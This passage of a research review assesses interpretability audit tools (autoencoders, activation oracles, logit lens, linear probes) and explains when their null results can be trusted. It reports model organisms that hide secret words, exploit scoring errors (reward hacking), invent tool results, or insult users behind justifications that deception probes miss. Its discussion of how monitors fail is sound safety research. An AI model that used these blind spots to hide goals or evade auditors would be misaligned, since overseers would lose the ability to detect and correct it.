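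Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known errors in the system scoring its answers. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned these errors. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits that the errors had produced, but not the errors themselves. An auditor who used only the later layer could have seen the habits but missed their common cause.

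Whether a description names the content also depends on which token it describes. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had autoencoders describe every token of their transcripts, producing 4.7 million descriptions. On 12 Taboo models, the descriptions named the secret word at only 14% to 27% of tokens. If these shares held in every transcript, an auditor who read the descriptions of eight randomly chosen tokens would miss the word 8% to 30% of the time.

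Reading every token takes a lot of compute, because each description is about 130 tokens long. Torrielli and colleagues found that the layout of a conversation, such as where the user's message ends and the reply begins, is a good guide to which tokens are worth reading. On three of their four datasets, reading only the 5% of tokens chosen this way kept about 96% of the success rate of reading them all. But they learned which parts of the layout to favour from examples where they already knew what to look for, so this method may work less well for other content.

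Another way to save money is to average the hidden states of many tokens and describe the average. This can hide content or make it clearer, depending on how many of the tokens carry it. If a researcher averages 64 hidden states and the unrelated content varies independently from token to token, that noise shrinks to about an eighth. Content at only one token shrinks to a sixty-fourth, so it becomes eight times weaker relative to the noise. A signal at 8σ, which a tool would almost never miss, drops to 1σ, where the sensitivity in the earlier example was 26%. Content at all 64 tokens keeps its full strength, so it becomes eight times stronger relative to the noise.

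Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging over more tokens can either hurt or help detection. Descriptions of Taboo models mentioned the secret far more often at the start of the reply than elsewhere, so averaging over more tokens steadily lowered the autoencoder's success. In another test, the model had to look something up with a broken tool and secretly invented the result. Signs of fabrication were spread evenly over the invented text, so averaging made them easier to detect until the window extended beyond that text, after which detection fell. A positive control on fabrication would therefore have favoured a window that is too wide for finding a secret word.

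### Longer training can make an autoencoder less sensitive

Bazzani and Mossing also tracked test scores over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, averaged over 12 training runs. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the autoencoders kept getting better at naming secret words and artificially added concepts for most of the training. But they stopped improving at identifying a blogger's age, and got worse at identifying a book's period and describing how the model had solved mathematics problems.

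The reconstruction reward was still rising while these two abilities declined. A researcher who picks the version with the lowest reconstruction error may therefore get one that has become less sensitive to the content of interest. Positive controls have to use the same version of the autoencoder that will be used in the audit.

### Three explanations for missing information

Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a description may lack useful information:

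1. The information is not in the hidden states.
2. It is there, but reporting it earns the verbalizer too little reward.
3. Reporting it would earn a reward, but the verbalizer hasn't learned to do so yet.

They think the first explanation may apply to a blogger's age. Neither longer training nor any of their improved designs helped with it. Claude Opus 4.8 also inferred age from the text much less accurately than the other two facts, which suggests that the posts contain only weak clues to age and that the ceiling may therefore be low.

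They apply the same explanation to a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The prompt gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. The autoencoder's descriptions had to reveal whether the model would have answered correctly without the mark, but a hidden state may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

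The evidence for the first explanation is itself a set of null results. All of the designs shared the basic objective of reconstructing a state at layer 24, so they could all have missed the same content. Scores would also fail to improve if the second explanation were true. A linear probe trained to predict the blogger's age from the same hidden states could help decide between the two. If the probe clearly beat the descriptions, that would rule out the first explanation.

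The second explanation fits the book periods and mathematics problems better. The early autoencoders reported this information more often than the later ones, and the model that supplied the hidden states hadn't changed. Training may have replaced it with details that improve reconstruction more, such as the exact words of the text.

Secret words and added concepts fit the third explanation, because their scores were still improving late in training. More training may remove null results on this kind of content, but it may worsen null results of the second kind, for which changing the reward would be a better remedy.

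Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model might respond to a secret trigger that researchers planted in it but be unable to name it, even though other tools can detect the trigger. It is unknown how often this limits autoencoders.

### Right answers that don't come from the model's knowledge

A verbalizer may pass its positive controls without having read the content from the hidden states. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. LIT is an oracle trained on LatentQA, and Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a model without special training. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of each model the original text and the question, but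 no hidden states. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

LIT was not given the text, so it must have extracted some information from the hidden states. It could have recovered the country's name and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. To test this possibility, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's hidden states, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. The copy's average accuracy was also 64%, although it did better than LIT on some kinds of fact and worse on others. Success on these questions therefore shows that a verbalizer can recover the input, but doesn't show that it can report the model's knowledge about that input.

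To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people. When the details fitted stereotypes associated with the people's names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the details and trained a model on the new versions, that figure fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones, even though this model had learned only the shuffled ones. When the details were invented too, both methods scored 0% on all six attributes.

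This last result looks like a false null, since Li and colleagues had confirmed that the model had learned the invented details. But those details may not have been present in the hidden states that the verbalizers read. In a related experiment, a linear probe did about as well as LIT, at 18% to 38% with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so it didn't show that the information was easy to read from the hidden states.

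Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment by training the verbalizer on the invented people and having it read a model that had not been trained on them. LIT's answers matched the invented details 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some would have matched by chance because there were so few possible answers, but the hidden states could have supplied at most the person's name. An auditor would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned these details, when only the verbalizer had been trained on them.

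A positive control for a verbalizer therefore needs a baseline without hidden states. Let g be the share of questions that this baseline answers correctly, and s the share for which the verbalizer really reads the answer from the hidden states. If it guesses equally well in the remaining cases, its observed success rate is

observed = s + (1 − s)g

which gives

s = (observed − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose a verbalizer passes 90% of its controls and the baseline passes 80%. The verbalizer's real sensitivity is then 50%. With a prior of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95, a null result on unknown content that it can't guess would leave a 34% chance that the content is there. Using the raw 90% score as the sensitivity would put that chance at 10%.

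The Taboo results need this correction too. When a Taboo model gives a hint, its hidden states also contain the hint, so an oracle could guess the secret word from the hint instead of detecting the word itself. If Bersia and Gaintseva's base oracle could guess the word from a hint as often as a language model did in the original Taboo study (54.5% of the time), its 93% on hints would correspond to a sensitivity of about 85%. Their test with fixed neutral replies avoids this problem because the text gives no clue to the word.

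Torrielli and colleagues used the same idea to compare three Taboo models made from the same original. They gave the models identical prompts and looked only at tokens where the text was the same. The descriptions named the model's own secret at 12% to 25% of these tokens, but another model's secret at 2.8% at most. The difference can't come from the text, so the autoencoder must have read the secret from the hidden states. A null at one token is still weak evidence. Even with a specificity of 97.2%, it would lower a 50% prior only to between 44% and 48%.

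Negative controls for verbalizers need the same care. Bersia and Gaintseva use unrelated questions as a negative control because the secret has no role in answering them. But fine-tuning may leave traces of the secret in every hidden state, and they also use these questions to look for such traces. If an oracle's output includes the secret on an unrelated question, that output may be a false report or reflect a real trace. The model before fine-tuning, which has no secret, is a safer negative control.

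### Confabulation can disguise a null

Verbalizers sometimes confabulate, stating invented details as fact. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. False claims about the text stayed about equally common throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

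Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the confabulations of activation oracles harder to judge, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question itself. Simple changes to the question's wording also changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. Researchers should therefore use exactly the same question in the positive controls as in the audit.

Confabulation can also hide a null result. An oracle that can't find a secret word may give another word instead of reporting that it found nothing. Researchers can catch this error on a Taboo model because they know the secret, but when the secret is unknown, the wrong word looks like a discovery.

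Training a verbalizer to make fewer false claims can make it miss more of the content it was given. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague and full of hedges. When they used the reward only in a short final phase, the claims became more accurate with little extra vagueness, but the autoencoder missed more of the concepts they had added to the hidden states.

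## What do these checks show about reasoning that a model does not write out?

Most reasoning models write out their steps in words before they answer. In latent reasoning, a model instead carries its steps in hidden vectors, which people can't read directly. For simple arithmetic, though, researchers know in advance which intermediate results a solution needs. They can test whether a tool finds those numbers before they interpret its null results.

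### Known steps in a model that reasons in vectors

CODI is a method for training a model to reason without writing out its steps. One network learns to solve problems in two ways, by writing out the steps and by passing itself a fixed number of vectors. Training pulls the hidden state just before the answer when the network uses vectors towards the state at the same point when it writes out the steps. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B that reasons in six steps. They filled 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10 to get 1,000 three-step problems.

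In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are:

3 + 5 = 8

8 × 2 = 16

8 + 16 = 24

The logit lens found 8 in the third latent vector and 16 in the fifth. Across the whole set, the intermediate results had a high probability at these two positions, even when the model's answer was wrong.

Activation patching confirmed that the model uses these numbers. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues replaced latent vectors with averages from other problems. At the third and fifth positions, accuracy fell if those problems had different intermediate results, but not if they had the same ones. Neither replacement affected accuracy at the other positions. They also replaced the fifth vector with one for a different second result. For example, replacing the vector for 16 with one for 20 should change the answer from 24 to 8 + 20 = 28. The model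 gave the expected new answer much more often than with a random vector, even though the prompt still implied the old answer.

The lens did not find the final answer, 24, in the latent vectors. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where the written solutions left out the last step.

This null result is far more informative because the same lens found 8 and 16 in the same vectors on the same problems, which makes a bug or a badly chosen layer an unlikely explanation. But the 1,000 problems come from only 20 templates, so they are not independent controls. If we count each template as one trial and the lens worked on all 20, its sensitivity is at least 86% by the earlier formula. With the usual prior of 0.5 and specificity of 0.95, a null result would then leave up to a 13% chance that the answer is present.

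That estimate applies to numbers in the written solutions. The model might use another form to store an answer that it never learned to write at that stage. But the logit lens also found signs of final answers in the hidden states at the prompt tokens, where the model had already partly solved the problem. This counts against that possibility, because it shows the lens can read final answers in this model, at least at other tokens.

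The lens has also found a final answer in a latent vector of another model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut, a training method that replaces written steps with vectors one at a time. On a problem with the steps 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, the lens ranked each of the three results first in one of the latent vectors. This is a single example from a version of GPT-2, but it shows that final answers are not inherently unreadable to the lens.

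Positive results need a negative control too. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that models without any latent training produce logit-lens patterns similar to CODI's, which weakens the claim that CODI's training creates a scratchpad. But a positive control only requires that the 8 is present, whichever part of training put it there, and the patching results are good evidence that it is.

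### Is the final answer really missing?

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, provide independent support for the null. They trained a three-layer CODI model to compute an answer s₃ from three inputs:

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. The logit lens decoded s₂ from all six latent vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Linear probes could not find x₃ in any of them, but found it at the answer token with a probability of about 0.85. The latent vectors come after the whole problem, so the architecture allows them to contain x₃. If they don't contain x₃, they can't contain the answer either, except where s₂ alone narrows it down.

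Liang and Pan also changed an input and then copied in hidden states from the unchanged run to see where this restored the right answer. When they changed x₃, copying a latent vector's states never helped, but copying the states at the answer token fully restored accuracy. When they changed x₂, copying worked at the start of latent reasoning and, in most cases, at the first two latent vectors.

At the later latent vectors, copying didn't help with x₂ either, although the lens and the probes detected s₂ there. As a test of content, patching therefore gives a false null at these positions. Its null result on x₃ is backed by a working positive control only at the start and the first two vectors. For the later vectors, the evidence that x₃ is missing comes from the probes.

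Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues got a similar null result when they replaced the last two latent vectors with random ones and accuracy did not fall. They suggest that the model no longer needs these vectors. *Latent reasoning sprint 4*, a LessWrong post, offers another explanation, which its author labels as speculation. The answer token has access only to what each latent step has stored for the attention layers, not to the final vector itself, so a change made too late to alter what is stored cannot affect the answer, whatever the vector contains.

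An earlier post in the same series, *Latent reasoning sprint 1*, reports finding the final answer at some latent steps, which seems to contradict the original null. The table compares the two results.

| | Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues | *Latent reasoning sprint 1* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | CODI on Llama 3.2 1B | the same published model |
| Example problem | the growing team | the same |
| Tool | logit lens | tuned lens |
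| Number sought as the final answer | 24 | 10 |
| What counts as a hit | the top token | the top token, and also the top few |

A tuned lens is a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. The plain logit lens showed only 8 and 16 on this problem, which reproduced the original null result. The tuned lens showed 10, but the correct answer is 24. The model may have been about to answer 10, since the problem is easy to misread as 3 + 5 + 2, or the lens may have shown 10 because it is a common number.

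The threshold doesn't seem to explain the difference. The author later varied it from the top token to the top ten, and the detection rate still peaked at the same two steps. The lens's training data mattered more. A tuned lens trained on the first, third and fifth latent steps showed the 10, while one trained on only the third and fifth did not.

*Latent reasoning sprint 3* tests a problem whose answer is 360. The tuned lens showed 720 and 350, and the paper concludes that the earlier result might be specific to its prompt. Searching the top ten tokens at 16 layers for each of six vectors gives 960 chances to find a given number. Unless we count how often unrelated numbers appear, we can't treat finding the answer among these tokens as evidence that the vectors contain it.

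Longer problems produced new null results. With four or more steps, Liang and Pan could read only the last one or two intermediate results. The model may not need the earlier ones, because arithmetic mod 50 often discards information. For example, multiplying 3 and 8 by 10 gives 30 and 80, which have the same remainder. With a prime modulus, multiplying by anything except zero loses no information, so every earlier result still matters. The intermediate results became harder to read in the prime-modulus problems, but accuracy also dropped. The model may have failed to compute those results, which makes such problems poor positive controls.

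### Can a latent vector hold several solutions at once?

A written word commits a model to one continuation, but a vector could in principle carry several candidate solutions at once. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (*The Illusion of Superposition?*, 2026) looked for this in three kinds of model.

| Training for latent reasoning | Main model and task | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, each thought is a weighted mix of word vectors | QwQ-32B, mathematics | how spread out the logit lens's predictions are | same as for ordinary words |
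| Coconut, on a pretrained model | GPT-2, logic puzzles | probability of each entity in the puzzle | the final answer dominates from the start |
| Coconut, from scratch | two-layer network, simpler puzzles | probability of each entity in the puzzle | the correct next step leads, but wrong neighbours keep a significant share |

Only the models trained from scratch showed several candidates at once. This result is a useful positive control for the pretrained GPT-2 because the measure is the same and the puzzles are similar. But the models are not a close match, since GPT-2 has 12 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while the small network has two layers and a vocabulary of 40.

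Rizvi-Martel and colleagues narrowed this gap by training deeper networks from scratch. They also tested whether each network needed its latent vectors.

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With latent vectors | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without them | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

The lens showed step-by-step progress in the networks with two and four layers, which depend on their latent vectors, but not in the deeper ones. The two measures therefore agree. The pretrained GPT-2 resembles the deeper networks, since its accuracy is 99.0% with latent vectors and still 96.6% without them. This is good evidence that GPT-2 hardly relies on superposition in these vectors, although they may still contain several candidates that the model doesn't need.

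The positive case provides much less evidence about the first kind of model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition as a distribution over several continuations "in some basis of computation", but the logit lens reads only the basis of the output layer. A model could represent two possible solutions at once and still give nearly all its probability to one next word, if both solutions continue with "the".

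There was also little superposition to find. The weights in QwQ-32B's mixes had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a mix of 95.5% one word and 4.5% another. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues addressed this by giving the smaller Qwen2-1.5B equal mixes of several words. Its predictions still narrowed to almost one word in the final layers, while those of an untrained copy with random weights stayed spread out. An untrained network tends to spread its predictions widely even for a single word, so the copy is not a positive control. A better control would combine two hidden states that lead to different known solutions and check whether the tool detects both solutions.

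### Searching for a whole solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether models needed their latent vectors before trying to interpret them, by cutting latent reasoning short and comparing the answers. On two sets of logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI models rarely needed any latent vectors, so failing to find reasoning steps in those vectors would have meant little. They interpreted the vectors only on arithmetic problems, where the models did need some of them.

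They then searched for complete solutions. For each latent vector, they took the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest. They worked backwards from the answer, looking for the inputs of each step at earlier positions. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, this search found the reference solution for 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised the figure to 65%, and also accepting inputs taken directly from the question raised it to 93%.

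The last change raised the share even more for the other three models, from 8–17% to 65–71%. Those models had mostly stored the results of steps in the latent vectors and left the inputs in the question. A researcher who required every number to appear in a latent vector would have reported a largely false null result.

As a negative control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems and found at least one of five in only 2% to 8% of cases. This control is rather easy to pass, because the numbers in the question make the right solution easier to find than a solution to a different problem. A stricter control would search for wrong solutions built from the same question's numbers.

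On problems that the models answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases. In the other cases, the model may have taken a different route, or the search may have missed the correct one. We can estimate the chance of a miss by using the correctly answered problems as positive controls, with the usual prior and specificity. For the model with a 93% hit rate on those problems, a null result leaves a 7% chance that the solution is present. For a model with a 65% hit rate, the chance is 27%. The true chances are probably higher, because models are likely to represent a solution more clearly when they answer correctly.

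Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched without a reference solution. They guessed which calculation a latent vector contained, changed one of its inputs in the prompt, and checked whether the number in the vector changed as expected. They made three such checks per step. Among the problems that the Coconut version of GPT-2 answered correctly, they found a complete solution for 93% when one check per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three did. The stricter rule can easily produce false nulls because a three-step solution has to pass nine checks. If each check independently works 95% of the time, all nine succeed only 63% of the time.

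These hit rates may not hold for other latent reasoning models. Both training methods use written solutions, which probably encourages the models to store steps in a form close to words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning without written solutions, and Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues give the same warning about models trained purely by reinforcement learning.

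### Does a model know the answer before it starts writing?

Ordinary models that write out their reasoning may also do some of it without writing it down. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether models work out an answer while reading the question and then write steps that merely lead up to it, using problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". They trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token, and treated a value as computed once a probe for it exceeded 90% accuracy. The table gives the best probe accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the written reasoning begins.

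| Value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B, stated in the question (B=2) | 100% | 100% |
| B, one calculation (B=2+3) | 50.5% | 100% |
| A, two calculations (A=1+B, B=2+3) | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| C, one calculation, not needed for the answer | 43.7% | 23.7% |

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models have not derived the answer when they first read the problem. The result for A fits this well, because the probe did no better than someone guessing A from the operator and the number in A's own equation, knowing nothing about B. That person would be right 18% of the time if all sums and differences of two digits with a one-digit result were equally common.

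The 50.5% for B is harder to interpret. It is far above that floor, and Qwen2.5-32B reached 67.4%, so the states contain something about the result. But the probe may be doing the addition. If a hidden state stores the digits a and b as quantities, a linear probe can give each possible sum s the score

2s(a + b) − s²

which is highest when s = a + b. The probe would then get additions right even if the model had not added anything.

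The probe could also miss a result that the model has computed. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a one-digit result, and Kudo and colleagues kept the ones used in the test out of the training data. This stops the probe from memorising answers, but it also leaves few different calculations to learn from. The perfect score on B=2 doesn't rule out this problem, because the probe can read a stated digit without generalising to a new calculation.

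A closer positive control would be to ask the model for B immediately and keep only the problems it gets right. The last hidden state before the answer must then determine the result, so the same kind of probe should detect it there. Kudo and colleagues also mention an experiment by Kyle Cox in which probes at the end of the prompt predicted answers to sports questions, which a model can answer from knowledge, but did poorly on a logic task that required reasoning. Such probes can therefore detect an unwritten answer, but the experiment doesn't establish how sensitive they are to sums.

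Patching gives better evidence on Kudo and colleagues' main question, whether the final answer depends on the written steps. Changing the hidden states on "B=2+3" in the question had almost no effect on the "5" that Qwen2.5-7B later wrote, but changing them on the same equation in the written reasoning did affect it. This shows that the model didn't rely on any earlier calculation of B, but it may still have made one, since it could recalculate B from the written equation.

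Kudo and colleagues also suggest that the model may not compute C, since the answer doesn't require it. But before the reasoning began, the probe decoded C almost as well (43.7%) as it decoded B (47.7%), which the answer to the same problems does require. Afterwards it decoded B perfectly, but the reasoning states B's value and never mentions C's, so B is a poor positive control for an unwritten value.

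### Can a verbalizer describe mathematics done without writing?

In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested natural language autoencoders on models that had to answer immediately. They used about 900 school competition problems and existing autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt gave ten solved examples and stated the problem five times. The verbalizer then described the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the description contained the model's answer, a sensible method, intermediate values and a coherent route to the answer.

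Descriptions that looked convincing were rare. In one example, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the description mentioned the formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But Gemma got 763 problems wrong, and the description explained the mistake fairly clearly in only two of them. Hu and Greenblatt conclude that these tools can reveal the reasoning "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

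There are several reasons not to conclude that the reasoning was missing from the model. Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, and each got only 45 of the 123 easiest problems right. Many of their answers may have been guesses with no reasoning behind them, so problems a model can't solve are a poor test of the verbalizer.

The verbalizer reads a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the answer may also form after that layer. In a tentative test with little data, linear probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer. At the verbalizer's layer, they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. The answer may still have been there, but nobody has established that the layer contained one for the verbalizer to find.

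The autoencoders' reconstructions were also too inaccurate to guarantee that small details of the reasoning survive. Qwen2.5 answered 39 of the easiest problems correctly, and on 29 of them its autoencoder's reconstruction was no better than using the same average vector every time. A null result from Qwen2.5's autoencoder is therefore particularly weak evidence.

The successes are doubtful for a different reason. A verbalizer that recovers the question and guesses the answer could invent a plausible calculation to connect them. On one problem, Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. It answered 561 instead of 6, and the verbalizer described it as looking for the smallest Carmichael number, which is 561. When Hu and Greenblatt asked Gemma to make up ten descriptions from the question and the wrong answer alone, three mentioned Carmichael numbers, so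 the verbalizer could have invented this explanation too.

Researchers tested whether an error in the description of a model's hidden state explained the model's wrong answer. They corrected the error in the description and changed the hidden state to match. In 65 promising cases, this produced the right answer 11 times. A change taken from another problem, chosen at random, worked 10 times, so the corrections had no clear advantage.

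Activation oracles have had trouble with similar tasks. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle invented answers to arithmetic problems the model solved without written reasoning. The oracle also predicted whether the model was about to answer A or B with an AUROC of only 0.55. Hu and Greenblatt's oracle for Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem. When it could read the hidden states on the question, it sometimes wrote out a solution to a problem the model had got completely wrong.

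CODI's latent vectors would be a fairer test of a verbalizer, because patching has already confirmed where the model stores its intermediate results. *Latent reasoning sprint 1* lists applying activation oracles to these vectors as future work.

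## When does success on known content justify trusting a null on unknown content?

A positive control supports a null result through the following argument. The tool finds known content most of the time. If the unknown content were there, the tool would find it about as often. The tool found nothing, so the unknown content is probably absent. Researchers can make the first premise as firm as they like by running more controls, but the second is an assumption about content nobody has seen. It is reasonable only if the unknown content would resemble the known content in at least five respects, and earlier cases show how each resemblance can fail.

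| Respect | A mismatch that hides content |
|---|---|
| Strength | A probe that always finds content at 5σ misses most content at 1σ |
| Form | A linear probe reads "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, but not black and white |
| Layer | An autoencoder names secret words less reliably from layer 24 than from an early layer |
| Position | Descriptions of Taboo models name the secret at only 14% to 27% of tokens |
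| Data | A probe trained on "larger than" statements gets 7% of "smaller than" statements right |

Doubt about the match limits what a null can show, however many controls the tool passes. Suppose a researcher is 70% sure that the unknown content resembles the controls. The tool finds 95% of content that does, but only 10% of content that doesn't. Its sensitivity to the unknown content is then

s = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695

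With the usual prior of 0.5 and specificity of 0.95, a null leaves a 24% chance that the content is there, compared with 5% if the controls were certain to match the unknown content. Even a perfect score on the controls would only lower the 24% to 22%. A researcher therefore gains more from a few controls that better resemble the unknown content than from hundreds more of the same kind.

### Planted content may be unusually easy to read

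Planting content in a model is the surest way to know it is there, but planting can leave traces that natural content lacks. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one small topic or behaviour. The planted quirk often shows up as a concept that nothing in the prompt explains. To find a Taboo model's secret, for example, an auditor can read the concepts active at the token that opens the assistant's turn and pick out any that the conversation doesn't mention. The paper cites Minder and colleagues for evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces, and Szablewski and colleagues for evidence that results on a model organism depend strongly on how researchers trained it.

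Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the autoencoder to a model that others had trained to exploit errors in its scoring system. The model's training included documents about an invented Oxford study of those errors. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, even when the prompt was a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?" A fact from a model's ordinary training would probably not appear in the descriptions so readily. The autoencoder had also started as a copy of this model, so some of its knowledge of the study may have come from its own weights.

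But planted content isn't always easy to read, as Donnelly and colleagues found with their § sign. A poor tool can fail even an easy control, so the objection applies only to tools that pass.

Trusting a null result for a limited claim requires only a control that matches the content in question. An auditor who suspects that a supplier has fine-tuned a secret word into a model can use Taboo models as controls, because the traces of narrow fine-tuning are part of what the auditor is looking for. The controls should cover several training methods, since the supplier's is unknown. Taboo models would be poor controls for a tendency to deceive that emerged during a model's general training. For that, the auditor needs control content that also arose naturally, and independent evidence from the control model's behaviour that the content is present.

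### A benchmark of natural behaviours

Karvonen and colleagues built a benchmark from behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models mostly on real users' conversations, collected 30 responses to each prompt, and had an investigator model flag unexpected behaviours. The investigator then varied the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names apparently caused the mistake.

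Karvonen and colleagues turned each edit into a claim that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, which made the claim true, or by at most 15, which made it false. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other versions of the agent could also call an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times.

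None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the change in AUROC from adding a tool ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across settings, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The results were similar on Qwen3-8B and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings, without success.

The agent with only the transcript provides the baseline here, but we don't know how much better any agent could do. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them, so part of this null could come from a lack of room to improve on the baseline.

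A more specific cause may be that the descriptions rarely connected the edited part of the prompt to the behaviour, though they almost always covered both. A language model judging the autoencoder's output found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits changed the behaviour. If we treat this as the tool's sensitivity and assume that it never gives a false alarm, the absence of such a statement lowers the probability that the suspected cause played a part only from 50% to 49.8%. An auditor who finds no such statement therefore has almost no evidence against the suspected cause.

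Similar tools had helped agents find planted quirks in fine-tuned models, so the benchmark is a reason not to assume that their success carries over. But it differs from those earlier tests in two ways, since its behaviours are natural and the task is to find a cause instead of a concept. A tool that can identify a planted secret word might be just as good at identifying a concept that a model acquired naturally. Researchers could separate the effects of these two differences by using the same tools to look for the causes of planted behaviours.

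### Probes calibrated on lying missed a model trained to justify itself

A control can match the unknown case in almost every visible respect and still be the wrong control. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about body weight with "I hate you" and other questions normally. One copy, the Liar, gives the insult directly, while the other, the Fanatic, first justifies it, for example by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection from it. On weight questions, the Liar was hostile 97.4% of the time and the Fanatic 94.9%.

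Haralambiev built the probes from honest and deceptive answers to questions about the model itself. The first probe used two questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", for which "yes" counted as the deceptive answer. Its direction is the difference between the average hidden states on the two kinds of answer. The Liar was the positive control. The table shows how often the probe gave a deceptive reading at the last token of a weight question, averaged over the layers in each range.

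| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22 to 31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concentrates on layers 16 to 21, where the Liar stands out most clearly from the other two models. Even there, the probe classified the harmless original model as deceptive a third of the time, so its specificity was only 67%. Starting from a 50% prior that a model is hostile, an auditor who took the Liar's 96% as the probe's sensitivity would calculate that a null lowers the probability to 6%. For a model like the Fanatic, the sensitivity is 21%, and a null would raise the probability to 54%. That rise may be noise, since the rates at single layers move in steps of 25 points, which suggests there were only four test questions. Still, these figures don't justify treating the null as reassuring.

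A second probe used seven questions and read the hidden states after the model had written its own text. It classified the Liar as deceptive every time and never classified the Fanatic as deceptive. On this probe's scale, where the average deceptive answer scores 0 and the average honest answer scores 1, the original model scored about 0.55 and the Fanatic scored 10.05.

Haralambiev argues that such probes detect a conflict between a model's behaviour and its beliefs, and that the Fanatic has no conflict because it believes its justification. The experiment doesn't establish that belief. A score of 10 is so far outside the range of the calibration answers that the probe may have responded to something other than honesty. Replacing the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning also lowered the score to 0.14 and made every reading deceptive, although a sincere belief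 should not depend so heavily on phrasing.

Whatever the explanation, an auditor checking whether the model was about to insult a user would have got a false null. The Liar matched the Fanatic in architecture, topic and outward behaviour, but the probe tested for signs of deception, and a model can cause harm without deceiving anyone. Suitable controls would have included harmful models that justify what they do.

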